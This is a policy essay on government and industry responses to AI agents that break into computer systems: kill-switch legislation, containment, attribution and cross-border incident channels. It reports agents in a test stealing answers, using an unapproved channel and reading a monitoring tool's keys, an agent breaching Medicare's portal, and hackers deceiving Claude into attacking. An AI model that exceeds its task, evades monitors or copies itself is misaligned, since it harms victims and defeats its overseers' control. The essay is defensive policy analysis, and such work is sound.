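Attackers who use AI agents leave defenders less time to deliberate. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) covers tools that let criminals and spies use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. By then, CISA had responded to many such incidents in federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. The tools exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attacks but let attackers try more targets and routes at once.

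A CISA alert on agentic AI intrusions tells organisations to name the people who may carry out containment actions during an incident, and to approve and test those actions beforehand. Staff should also rehearse their plans and practise saving evidence quickly, including the contents of a computer's memory. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports on the alert. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the FBI promoted its own six-step programme, Countershift, on 1 December. One of its aims is to get reports of intrusions to responders sooner.

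Advance approval removes the most avoidable delay, which is finding someone senior enough to approve the action. But the supervisor at Colonial Pipeline already had authority to stop work, and using it quickly caused a fuel shortage, so advance approval needs limits. A night-shift engineer might be allowed to disconnect any single server, suspend any account or pause any internal test, but need a second person's approval for anything that would interrupt a hospital or a fuel supply. That second person must be reachable within minutes.

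The alert advises organisations on attacks by people using AI tools. Most of its advice would work just as well against an agent that nobody had instructed, because a stolen password is as useful to the agent as to a person. But the alert does not cover how a victim gets a developer to stop the model.

### Where cyber habits fail

Cyber responders usually change stolen credentials, close the flaw, disconnect infected machines and rebuild them from clean copies. Hugging Face did most of this in July, and it worked. But rebuilding can destroy evidence, because switching a machine off erases its memory and wiping it deletes everything else stored there. A hacked machine's memory may contain an agent's instructions and notes, and perhaps the name of the model behind it, which could establish whether anyone told the agent to attack.

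Responders can avoid most of this conflict by disconnecting the machine while leaving it on, then copying its memory and disks, and only then wiping it. If a hospital needs 200 machines back within the hour, staff may have to copy five and wipe the others, which is a reasonable compromise if somebody chooses the five deliberately.

Copies held elsewhere are a harder problem. Suppose agents are running in 1,024 organisations and responders have a 99 per cent chance of finding and removing them from each. They would still miss the agents in about ten. If the number of affected organisations kept doubling every 12 hours, it would be back to about 1,000 in a little over three days. Removing agents therefore achieves little unless responders also close the flaws that let them in. The most powerful models are easier to detect than ordinary computer viruses because they are very large files that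 need specialised chips. Network owners can look for unusually big transfers, and cloud companies can look for unexplained use of those chips.

No developer can recall a model that it has released for anyone to download. Hugging Face's staff turned to one such model, GLM-5.2, in July because they could run it themselves. For the same reason, its developer could not switch off another user's copy if it misbehaved. A website can remove the file, which may slow new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies. Containment then depends on the companies that rent out computers, on internet providers and on the victims' own defences. Officials would most need to reach these groups, so a contact list that covers only developers would be inadequate.

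Finally, essential services may depend on the system that officials want to stop. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent referrals, a sudden shutdown would leave staff to sort the queue by hand, perhaps without recent practice. Defenders can depend on the system too, since many now use AI models to sift security alerts. The dependence also crosses borders. After Commerce's June order, researchers argued in a paper publicised by the University of Surrey that Britain should record the loss of access to advanced AI on its national risk registers and negotiate guarantees of access with other governments.

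### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it, including affiliates' earnings, in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, the revenue condition could exclude a company whose only large model had just gone on sale. CISA could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

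Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. CISA would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would have to consider requiring milder measures too, including throttling the system, disabling a capability, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

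An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), tells users how the order may affect them, and confirms that it has complied.
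4. CISA checks this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. The secretary also reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

This is a sensible order of events for an emergency, because a company cannot delay a shutdown by arguing about it. However, a company that objects to a mistaken order could wait a week for an answer. The duty to preserve evidence is also useful, but it starts only with the order, so a company that had wiped its machines the day before would have broken no rule in the bill. Preserved weights also need strong protection against theft, because anyone who stole them could run the model.

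Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine would total $7.3 billion over a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. CISA could impose the fine only after giving notice and a chance for a hearing, and the emergency might be over by then. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a judge's order would probably worry a large company more than the fine. A shutdown would still rely on the company's cooperation, as DW noted in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), because its engineers would have to carry it out.

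The bill has not become law. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). House Democrats had elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November. He wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in early January. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce it.

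### Would the bill have covered the July attack?

A covered incident must fit one of four descriptions and happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. If we ignore the testing exclusion, the July attack fits the definition fairly well.

| Covered incident | Did the July attack fit? |
|---|---|
| The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | Apparently not |
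| Unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | No |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Arguably, since agents used an unapproved message board and read keys to OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| "Loss-of-control scenario": the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Probably, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to steal test answers from another company |

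Only the second description requires harm. The fourth is very broad, and it differs from the usual sense of loss of control because the company might still be able to stop the system at any time. Taken literally, it could oblige companies to report trivial cases of an agent doing the wrong task.

OpenAI's lawyers would have a good argument that the testing exclusion applied. The agents were taking a planned test of hacking skill, and everything they did to Hugging Face was an attempt to pass it. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a "controlled environment", and a test that has spilled onto the internet plainly doesn't meet that definition. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and that phrase must cover some tests that aren't red-teaming, or it would add nothing. OpenAI's lawyers could say it covers this kind of test. Broadband Breakfast also points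 out that the attack began inside the test.

The government could reply that the exclusion depends on where the incident happened, and that the break-in happened on the servers of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in any test. This seems the better reading of the bill's purpose. The exclusion makes sense as a way to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely in a laboratory without reporting each result, but much less sense if it lets a developer avoid a shutdown order because its agents began a real attack during a test. The wording still leaves enough doubt for a company to contest an order. Congress could remove that doubt by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone who has not agreed to the test.

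The bill may cover OpenAI's prototype even though it is unreleased. The bill applies to companies that offer systems to others, but it defines the technology solely by the cost of its computing. OpenAI would probably qualify through the models it sells, and its prototype would then count if it had cost enough to develop. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only the systems that companies offer to others, and a lawyer could likewise argue that the company must sell the same system that misbehaved. CISA could settle this in its rules.

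The bill's text may fit the July case awkwardly because its drafters had not heard of the case. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the June dispute over Anthropic's models. But the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked.

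Even a perfectly worded power would have made little difference in July. Officials would not have known whom to order, because until 20 July neither company knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The bill's 15-day reporting deadline, like California's, would have expired a week after OpenAI deactivated the main model. The power would matter if officials knew which developer was responsible and that developer refused to act or couldn't decide.

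### Britain's proposal to shut down data centres

Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would create a power to shut down data centres as well as software. Eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored it. The campaign group ControlAI, which also supports the American bill, helped draft it (*UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). Sobel told the House of Commons that Britain had "no big red button to shut down a data centre" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

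*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow ministers to make regulations that let the secretary of state shut down a data centre or an AI system in it. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer system, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. The power would apply whether the AI had acted alone or on somebody's instructions.

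| | American bill | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | A large AI company | A data-centre operator or, perhaps, the provider of an AI system |
| When officials can act | After a covered incident has occurred | When a compromise is reasonably likely to lead to large-scale harm |
| Systems in testing | Excluded, though the wording is disputed above | No separate exclusion, but the system must be available to many people in Britain or to essential services |
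| Preparation | Ability to throttle or stop the system | Shutdown equipment, secure communications and regular drills |
| Checks | Report to Congress, petition, appeals court | Report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court, which can award compensation for some enforcement actions |
| Restarting | No set procedure | Incident report and preventive measures first |

The British trigger is better suited to a fast-moving incident because officials would not have to wait for the harm. They would still need more than suspicion, since something must already have been compromised. The required drills are another strength because operators would find out before an incident whether a shutdown order reaches the right person.

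Sobel said the amendment would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, but its definition includes only systems already available to many people or to essential services. A prototype in a private test would not meet that definition, so the amendment might not have covered the July models even if they had been running in Britain. Shutting down a whole building could also cut off unrelated customers, including hospitals that store their records there.

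MPs debated the amendment on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed a similar power in the House of Lords (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*, 2026). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available or developers built it elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

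The government is right about a model that runs abroad. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, similarly warns that a domestic order may reach only part of a system that runs in several regions. But this is a weak reason to have no power over computers in Britain. If agents were working from rented servers in Slough, cutting those servers off could protect their next victims while other governments dealt with the rest. The case is therefore stronger for a power over particular servers or accounts than for one over whole buildings.

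In October ministers tabled their own amendment, which would help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Officials could learn from inspections, in advance, where a model runs and who can stop it. If the model runs in California, a British minister would still have to persuade its developer or the American government to stop it.

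## Working out who is responsible and talking to other governments

Before asking a foreign government to help stop an AI system, a minister has to believe that an AI system is the problem. If advisers think a hostile state is attacking, they will recommend sharing the evidence only with close allies. Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident, and on whose behalf. Governments have decades of practice at attributing cyberattacks, but people carried out almost all of those attacks.

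### How officials attribute a cyberattack

Investigators first collect technical traces, such as the intruder's code, the addresses of its servers, the passwords it stole and the hours when it was active. They compare these with earlier attacks because hacking groups tend to reuse their tools. The traces often lead only as far as a rented or hijacked server in a third country. Intelligence agencies can sometimes go further by intercepting the hackers' messages or watching their network from inside. Analysts then name a likely culprit and state how confident they are, and political leaders decide whether to make the accusation public. The leaders have to consider which evidence they can release without exposing a source, and whether allies will support them when the accused government denies responsibility.

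Four common responses to a cyberattack depend on who is responsible. Prosecutors can indict the hackers, finance ministries can freeze their assets, leaders can publicly blame a government, and military or intelligence agencies can retaliate. All four are meant for people who chose to attack and might choose differently next time. Prosecutors normally have to prove that a person meant to enter a computer without permission. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers to find test answers has no assets to freeze, and a threat of retaliation would not deter it. Its developer does have assets, and might be more careful for fear of a fine. But punishing a careless developer is a job for regulators and courts, and needs different evidence from punishing a hostile state.

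### Iraq, the Winter Olympics and NotPetya

In February 1998, intruders entered unclassified computers at American air bases and other military sites. Senior officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt a military deployment, because the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq and some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. On 25 February, FBI agents searched the homes of two teenagers in California, and in March Israeli police arrested the 18-year-old who had coached them. The investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, had taken about three weeks. The timing of the intrusions and their connection to the Gulf turned out to be coincidences.

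The cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained deliberate false clues. On 9 February, during the opening ceremony, malicious software took down the Games' website and wireless network. One component contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it, which matched software from a North Korean group. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky then found that the record did not fit the rest of the program, so somebody must have copied it there. Other researchers had found code resembling that of Chinese groups. By late February, American intelligence officials were privately blaming Russia's military intelligence service, but the United States did not charge six of the service's officers until October 2020, 32 months after the attack.

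NotPetya shows how long the political stage can take. The malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting package on 27 June 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by the White House's estimate. Many people first took it for ordinary crime because it displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the files. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. Britain and the United States did not publicly blame Russia until 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack, and American sanctions followed in March. The Washington Post had reported in January that the CIA reached the same conclusion in November, so more than two months of the delay came after its analysts were confident.

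An AI control incident could be over, or out of control, long before any of these investigations produced an answer, so officials will have to make their most important early decisions without knowing who is responsible.

### A state's AI agents and agents that nobody instructed

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only at a few decision points in each operation. But the hackers had picked the targets and wanted the stolen information, whereas nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

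Such operations are becoming more common. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes how attackers used Claude to help steal data from Mexican government agencies over a month, beginning in December 2025. It also describes a 2026 attack on Taiwan by suspected China-linked hackers. According to the Israeli company Dream, AI agents carried out that attack from the first survey of government systems to the theft of data, then moved on to the government's IT suppliers.

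Under international law, a state is responsible for hackers who act on its instructions or under its control. It is not normally responsible if a private company's software attacks without anyone instructing it to, although it may have a duty to stop the attack once it knows about it. Governments disagree about how far that duty applies online.

However, the two cases can look almost identical on the victim's servers. Both kinds of agent may use the same stolen passwords and public hacking tools, pass through the same rented servers and work at the same speed, faster than any person could. An agent may also have learned its methods from published accounts of state hacking, so a resemblance to a known group would be weaker evidence than usual of that group's involvement.

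Even an agent's notes can mislead investigators. The hackers in the 2025 campaign told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. If investigators had found notes on a victim's machine about an authorised test, they might have concluded that a developer's experiment had escaped. The developer's records are better evidence because they can show which account ran the agent and what its user typed.

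People's suspicions will also depend on where the model comes from. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI. She told The Washington Post that the Hugging Face attack would have counted as cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. She is probably right about the reaction, but when people anywhere can download a Chinese model, its origin is weak evidence of who is using it.

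Covino and colleagues propose persistent, verifiable identifiers for AI agents that deal with critical infrastructure. These would help a power company recognise legitimate agents quickly, but would be less useful against an agent using stolen credentials. A spy agency would presumably leave the identifier off its own agents.

### Keeping three explanations open

Officials can protect themselves from settling on the wrong culprit by following a short procedure:

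1. In the first hour, write down three hypotheses: a state, criminals, and a system that nobody instructed. Record the evidence for each and name someone to argue for it. Allow for mixtures, such as a criminal's agent that goes far beyond its orders.
2. Contact all the major developers and cloud companies at once, and send them the times, addresses and stolen passwords so that they can search their logs.
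3. Ask each developer whether any of its own tests or internal agents could be responsible. Ask separately whether a customer is using its model for the attack, and if so what the customer told it to do.
4. Start every action that does not depend on the culprit's identity.
5. Hold back the others until a named official has reviewed all three hypotheses.

The second question in step 3 matters because a company can confirm that a model is its own without establishing whether anyone instructed it. In 2025, Anthropic could have confirmed that the model was its own, and a state would still have been responsible.

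A developer's answer that its agents were not responsible is useful only if the developer has searched well. Let *p* be the probability that responders first assign to an AI system having acted without instructions, and *d* the chance that a developer would recognise its own agents if they were responsible. If every developer answers no, the first probability falls to *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*). With *p* at 10 per cent, it falls to about 2 per cent if *d* is 80 per cent, but only to about 7 per cent if *d* is 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's staff would probably have answered no on 12 July 2026, about a week before they identified their own models. Officials should therefore ask again every few hours. No developer, however, has logs for a model that somebody has downloaded and run privately.

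The table separates actions by what officials need to know first.

| Action | What officials need to know |
|---|---|
| Close flaws, change passwords, isolate machines | How the intruder got in |
| Warn other possible victims | What the intrusion looks like |
| Suspend an account or rented server | Which one is attacking |
| Ask a developer to stop a model | Which model it is, but not why it is attacking |
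| Tell a foreign government that an attack is crossing its networks | The route |
| Indict someone | Which person did it, and that they meant to |
| Impose sanctions | Which person, company or government is responsible |
| Blame a state publicly, or retaliate | That the state is responsible, with enough confidence to defend the claim |

Everything down to the fifth row could begin on the first day. The groups sometimes conflict. For example, intelligence officers who suspect a state may want to leave the intruder alone for a while to watch it, which would be dangerous if the intruder were an AI agent copying itself. Someone senior should have to approve any such delay and set when it ends.

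### Would this give a guilty state an excuse?

A government caught hacking could claim that one of its country's AI systems had malfunctioned. If rivals routinely allowed for that possibility, states might attack more often and apologise afterwards. This is a serious objection, because other governments would find such a claim hard to disprove, and the state could control access to the developer's logs.

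But states already have other excuses. They blame criminals or patriotic volunteers, or deny everything, as Russia did over NotPetya. Officials can keep a third hypothesis, that an AI system escaped, open for a few days without accepting it. They can also insist that a government making this claim stop the system, preserve the logs, help the victims and let outsiders examine some of the evidence. A guilty state that agreed to all this would at least have ended its attack. One that refused, or that reported a similar accident every few months, always affecting convenient targets, would have given investigators evidence against it.

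Victims can also ask for compensation without proving intent. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object is liable for the damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in January 1978, Canada didn't have to prove that the Soviet Union had done it deliberately. Canada asked for about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. No such treaty covers AI systems, and satellites are much easier to trace. But under a similar rule, a country that falsely claimed an AI incident was an accident would still owe compensation.

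The objection is strongest when an attack is severe and continuing. A government that is losing its power grid may have to act against the computers carrying out the attack before it knows who controls them. It could aim to disable only those computers, a response it could justify under any of the three hypotheses.

### When a government's own cyber agent goes astray

The roles would reverse if a government sent an AI agent into one foreign network and it ended up in another. This is now plausible. In June 2026, Anthropic was reportedly helping the NSA use its Mythos model for offensive operations, according to Just Security. Later that summer, the president issued a memorandum directing officials to create a programme in which private companies would carry out cyber operations under federal control against foreign criminal groups. Just Security found nothing in the memorandum that excludes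 AI agents.

Under the memorandum, officials should also assume that a criminal group is a legitimate target unless the intelligence agencies can clearly show that it is connected to a foreign government. This rule is risky because a spy agency that hides its connection well looks like a criminal group. A contractor's agent could therefore enter a network that belongs to Russian or Chinese intelligence while its operators believed they were pursuing criminals. The memorandum prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force, but the agent would have to stay within those limits in a network whose owner its operators had misidentified.

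Earlier cyberweapons have also spread beyond their targets. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had reached about 100,000 computers by September 2010, some 40 per cent of them outside Iran. It did little harm elsewhere because its programmers had designed it to activate only on particular industrial equipment. NotPetya had no such restriction, and it even hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. An AI agent is harder to restrict in the way Stuxnet was, because its operators use it for its ability to choose its own methods.

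A government that lost control of its own cyber agent during a secret operation would know it was responsible, but would be reluctant to admit to the operation. If it stayed silent, its rival would be left to assume that the agent was following orders. Lawfare describes a similar military problem, in which an autonomous American system malfunctions in the South China Sea and the United States wants China to know that the behaviour is unintended. For a cyber agent, the most useful message would contain the addresses it was using and a way to shut it down. Officials could send this without describing the original target, but only if the operators had built in a shutdown method and kept reliable logs. Just Security recommends requiring both. Officials should also decide before each operation who may approve such a message.

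### Telling another government

Even friendly governments can be slow to hear about an incident. At about 4 a.m. on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of records of agents' work. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare found the email about 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox.

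The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*.

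The main treaty on warning other countries about an accident came from a similar failure. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government waited almost three days to tell the world. By then, workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to immediately notify any state that a radioactive release may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, though reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and later supply details such as the "assumed or established" cause. Each country must also keep a contact point open at all times.

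Governments could copy much of this for AI. They can send the notice before anyone has established the cause, and a contact point would have prevented the day and a half that OpenAI's email sat in an inbox. But an AI incident may be harder to trace than the radiation, which Swedish instruments could detect and meteorologists could follow back to its source using the wind. A country whose networks an AI agent has entered may never find out where the agent came from, so a government that stays silent is less likely to be found out than it would be after a nuclear accident.

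The 1963 agreement that set up the Washington–Moscow hotline required each side to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require either side to send a warning or reply to one. A second agreement, in 1971, required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. The word "unexplained" would be useful in an AI agreement because it would let a government give warning before deciding whom to blame.

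### Does any US–China channel cover AI incidents?

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but by mid-November it was not clear that anyone could use it. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing the AI channel as planned (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, public statements had not specified who would staff it, which incidents would call for a warning, or what either side should do after receiving one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

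The two governments describe the channel differently. In statements quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote of "SI incidents" and China of "AI incidents". The difference may only be a matter of translation, but American agencies have a specific definition of an SI control incident, and Chinese officials might reasonably include events outside it.

Existing hotlines would be a poor substitute. Karson and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the line between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call. In the earlier example of agents that double their victims every 12 hours, there would be 16 times as many victims by the end of that wait. Calls to Beijing on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an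 American spy plane collided in 2001.

Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel for American and Chinese civilian agencies to share technical facts about an incident without saying who was responsible. The State Department could run the American side with help from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese side with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Staff would exchange routine messages so that they already knew how to use the channel when an emergency came. The design is good because a country could ask for help without accusing anyone or admitting fault. Clearly hostile, state-run attacks would be handled elsewhere, which makes sense as long as staff do not have to rule out hostility before using the channel.

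Officials at each end also need the authority to act on a message. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through. Other countries have the same gap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed how 24 countries had prepared for AI risks. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. Cross-border information exchange and exercises were among the clearest weaknesses.

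### China's emergency procedures for AI

China has already put AI into its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases that officials use for earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics. They try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for warning signs, respond when one happens, and rebuild afterwards. The national emergency plan of February 2025 added AI security to the dangers authorities should monitor, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

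In September 2025 a Chinese national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to companies offering generative AI. Under the guidelines, which are not legally binding, companies should prepare plans, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly on problems and review their response afterwards. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The categories come from an existing national standard for cybersecurity incidents, so Chinese officials, like American ones, would probably start from a cyber procedure.

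Zhang and colleagues judge that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes, though an official safety framework now lists preventing loss of control among its principles. They recommend that regulators make developers test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level. They also suggest that cloud companies watch for AI systems copying themselves.

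Chinese authorities had some practice in early 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments. The national cyber emergency team warned that it could misunderstand its users and delete their emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance told organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour, shut the agent down and then trace the problem. This order is sensible because organisations can shut the agent down without knowing who is responsible.

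### How two governments could misread each other

Suppose AI agents escape from an American developer's internal test and enter the office network of a Chinese power company to get more computing power. If neither government knows what the intruders are, officials on both sides could follow reasonable procedures and still alarm each other.

| What officials or companies do | Their reason | How the other side could read it |
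|---|---|---|
| Chinese investigators trace the traffic to American servers and record a cyberattack | This is the closest category they have | Beijing is inventing an accusation |
| The developer says nothing for three days | Staff are checking logs and lawyers are reviewing the facts | Washington is hiding an operation |
| American agencies limit the evidence to people with security clearances | They may need to protect a source | The silence confirms that spies are involved |
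| Chinese technicians probe the American servers and disconnect part of the power company's network | They want to find the source and contain it | China is attacking, and preparing for a counterattack |
| The United States warns its allies and increases its surveillance of Chinese networks | This is normal during a serious incident | A coalition is getting ready to retaliate |

Each misreading makes the next one more plausible. A short message on the first day could interrupt the sequence. China could send the times and addresses and ask whether any American developer recognises the activity. The United States could answer that it does not know yet, has asked the companies to check, and will reply again in six hours. Neither government would be conceding anything. China might still suspect a trick, but it could check whether the attack slowed once the developer found its agents.

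An AI model can also cause a misreading by supplying false evidence. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to the report, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept it by force, as CNN later revealed and Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. An analyst was supervising the model throughout, and no system had escaped human control. Chinese officials watching those preparations would have had no reason to suspect that a faulty report was the cause.

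## Keeping military alerts from escalating the crisis

In the case of the Chinese ship, a single false report started American forces preparing for a fight. Armed forces plan many such preparations in advance and group the main ones into alert levels, which are grades of military readiness, each with its own prescribed actions. A leader who raises the level by one step may mean it only as a precaution. But staff at hundreds of bases then start working through their checklists, and a rival's intelligence officers can see much of what they do.

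### What raising the alert level does

The Pentagon created its Defense Condition (DEFCON) system in 1959 to coordinate increases in readiness, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. DEFCON 5 means normal peacetime readiness, and DEFCON 1 means war is imminent or under way. Air & Space's *These are the steps to follow right before you hear "Incoming!"* counts only four worldwide increases, in 1960, 1962, 1973 and 2001, and at least a dozen alerts limited to particular regions or units.

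Each military unit translates the DEFCON level into its own tasks. In 1964 an American reconnaissance wing gave its staff a secret checklist that summarised the levels and set out the duties of command posts and crews. Across the armed forces, raising the alert by one level can mean cancelling leave, moving bombers to other airfields, loading nuclear weapons and sending submarines to sea. A president who approves the change is unlikely to know more than a few of these steps.

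Leaders have used alerts to send messages as well as to protect their forces. In the 1950s and early 1960s American leaders showed "an almost reflexive reliance on displays of military force", according to *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. In October 1969 President Nixon ordered a nuclear alert to convince leaders in Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever it took to end the Vietnam War, as Sagan and Suri recount in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*.

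### Routines that nobody cancelled in 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces went to DEFCON 3, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2. Much of the evidence on the accidents that followed comes from political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

Early on 26 October, an air base in California launched an intercontinental missile in a test scheduled before the crisis. Crews there had been fitting nuclear warheads to other missiles since the alert began, so a Soviet observer who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the test for an attack. Nobody in Washington seems to have thought of cancelling it. The missile flew over the Pacific as planned, and there is no sign that Soviet leaders were alarmed.

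The next day, Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. This too was a routine flight that nobody had suspended. The northern lights hid the stars he was steering by, and he strayed over eastern Siberia for more than an hour. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters went up to escort him home. Because of the alert, ground crews had replaced the American fighters' ordinary missiles with nuclear ones. The Soviet fighters could not climb high enough to reach Maultsby, who glided back to Alaska with almost no fuel. Khrushchev pointed out to Kennedy the following day that Soviet officers could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

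### The alert of October 1973

In October 1973 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that Soviet and American troops enforce a ceasefire between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and hinted that the Soviet Union might act alone. Late on 24 October, Henry Kissinger and other senior officials met without President Nixon and raised the alert level of American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, which they wanted Soviet intelligence to notice. During the alert, 99.5 per cent of American intercontinental missiles were ready to launch, according to the National Security Archive, though most were ready in normal times too.

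The U.S. alert of October 1973 caused at least one accident. Sagan describes how repairmen at a bomber base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm, and crews started their engines before a duty officer called them back. According to the Soviet diplomat Viktor Israelyan, Soviet leaders were puzzled and angry, but Brezhnev preferred not to respond. The United States began to lower the alert within about two days. Historians disagree about whether the alert deterred a Soviet intervention or Brezhnev had never planned one. In either case, the crisis eased partly because Soviet leaders chose not to respond with an alert of their own.

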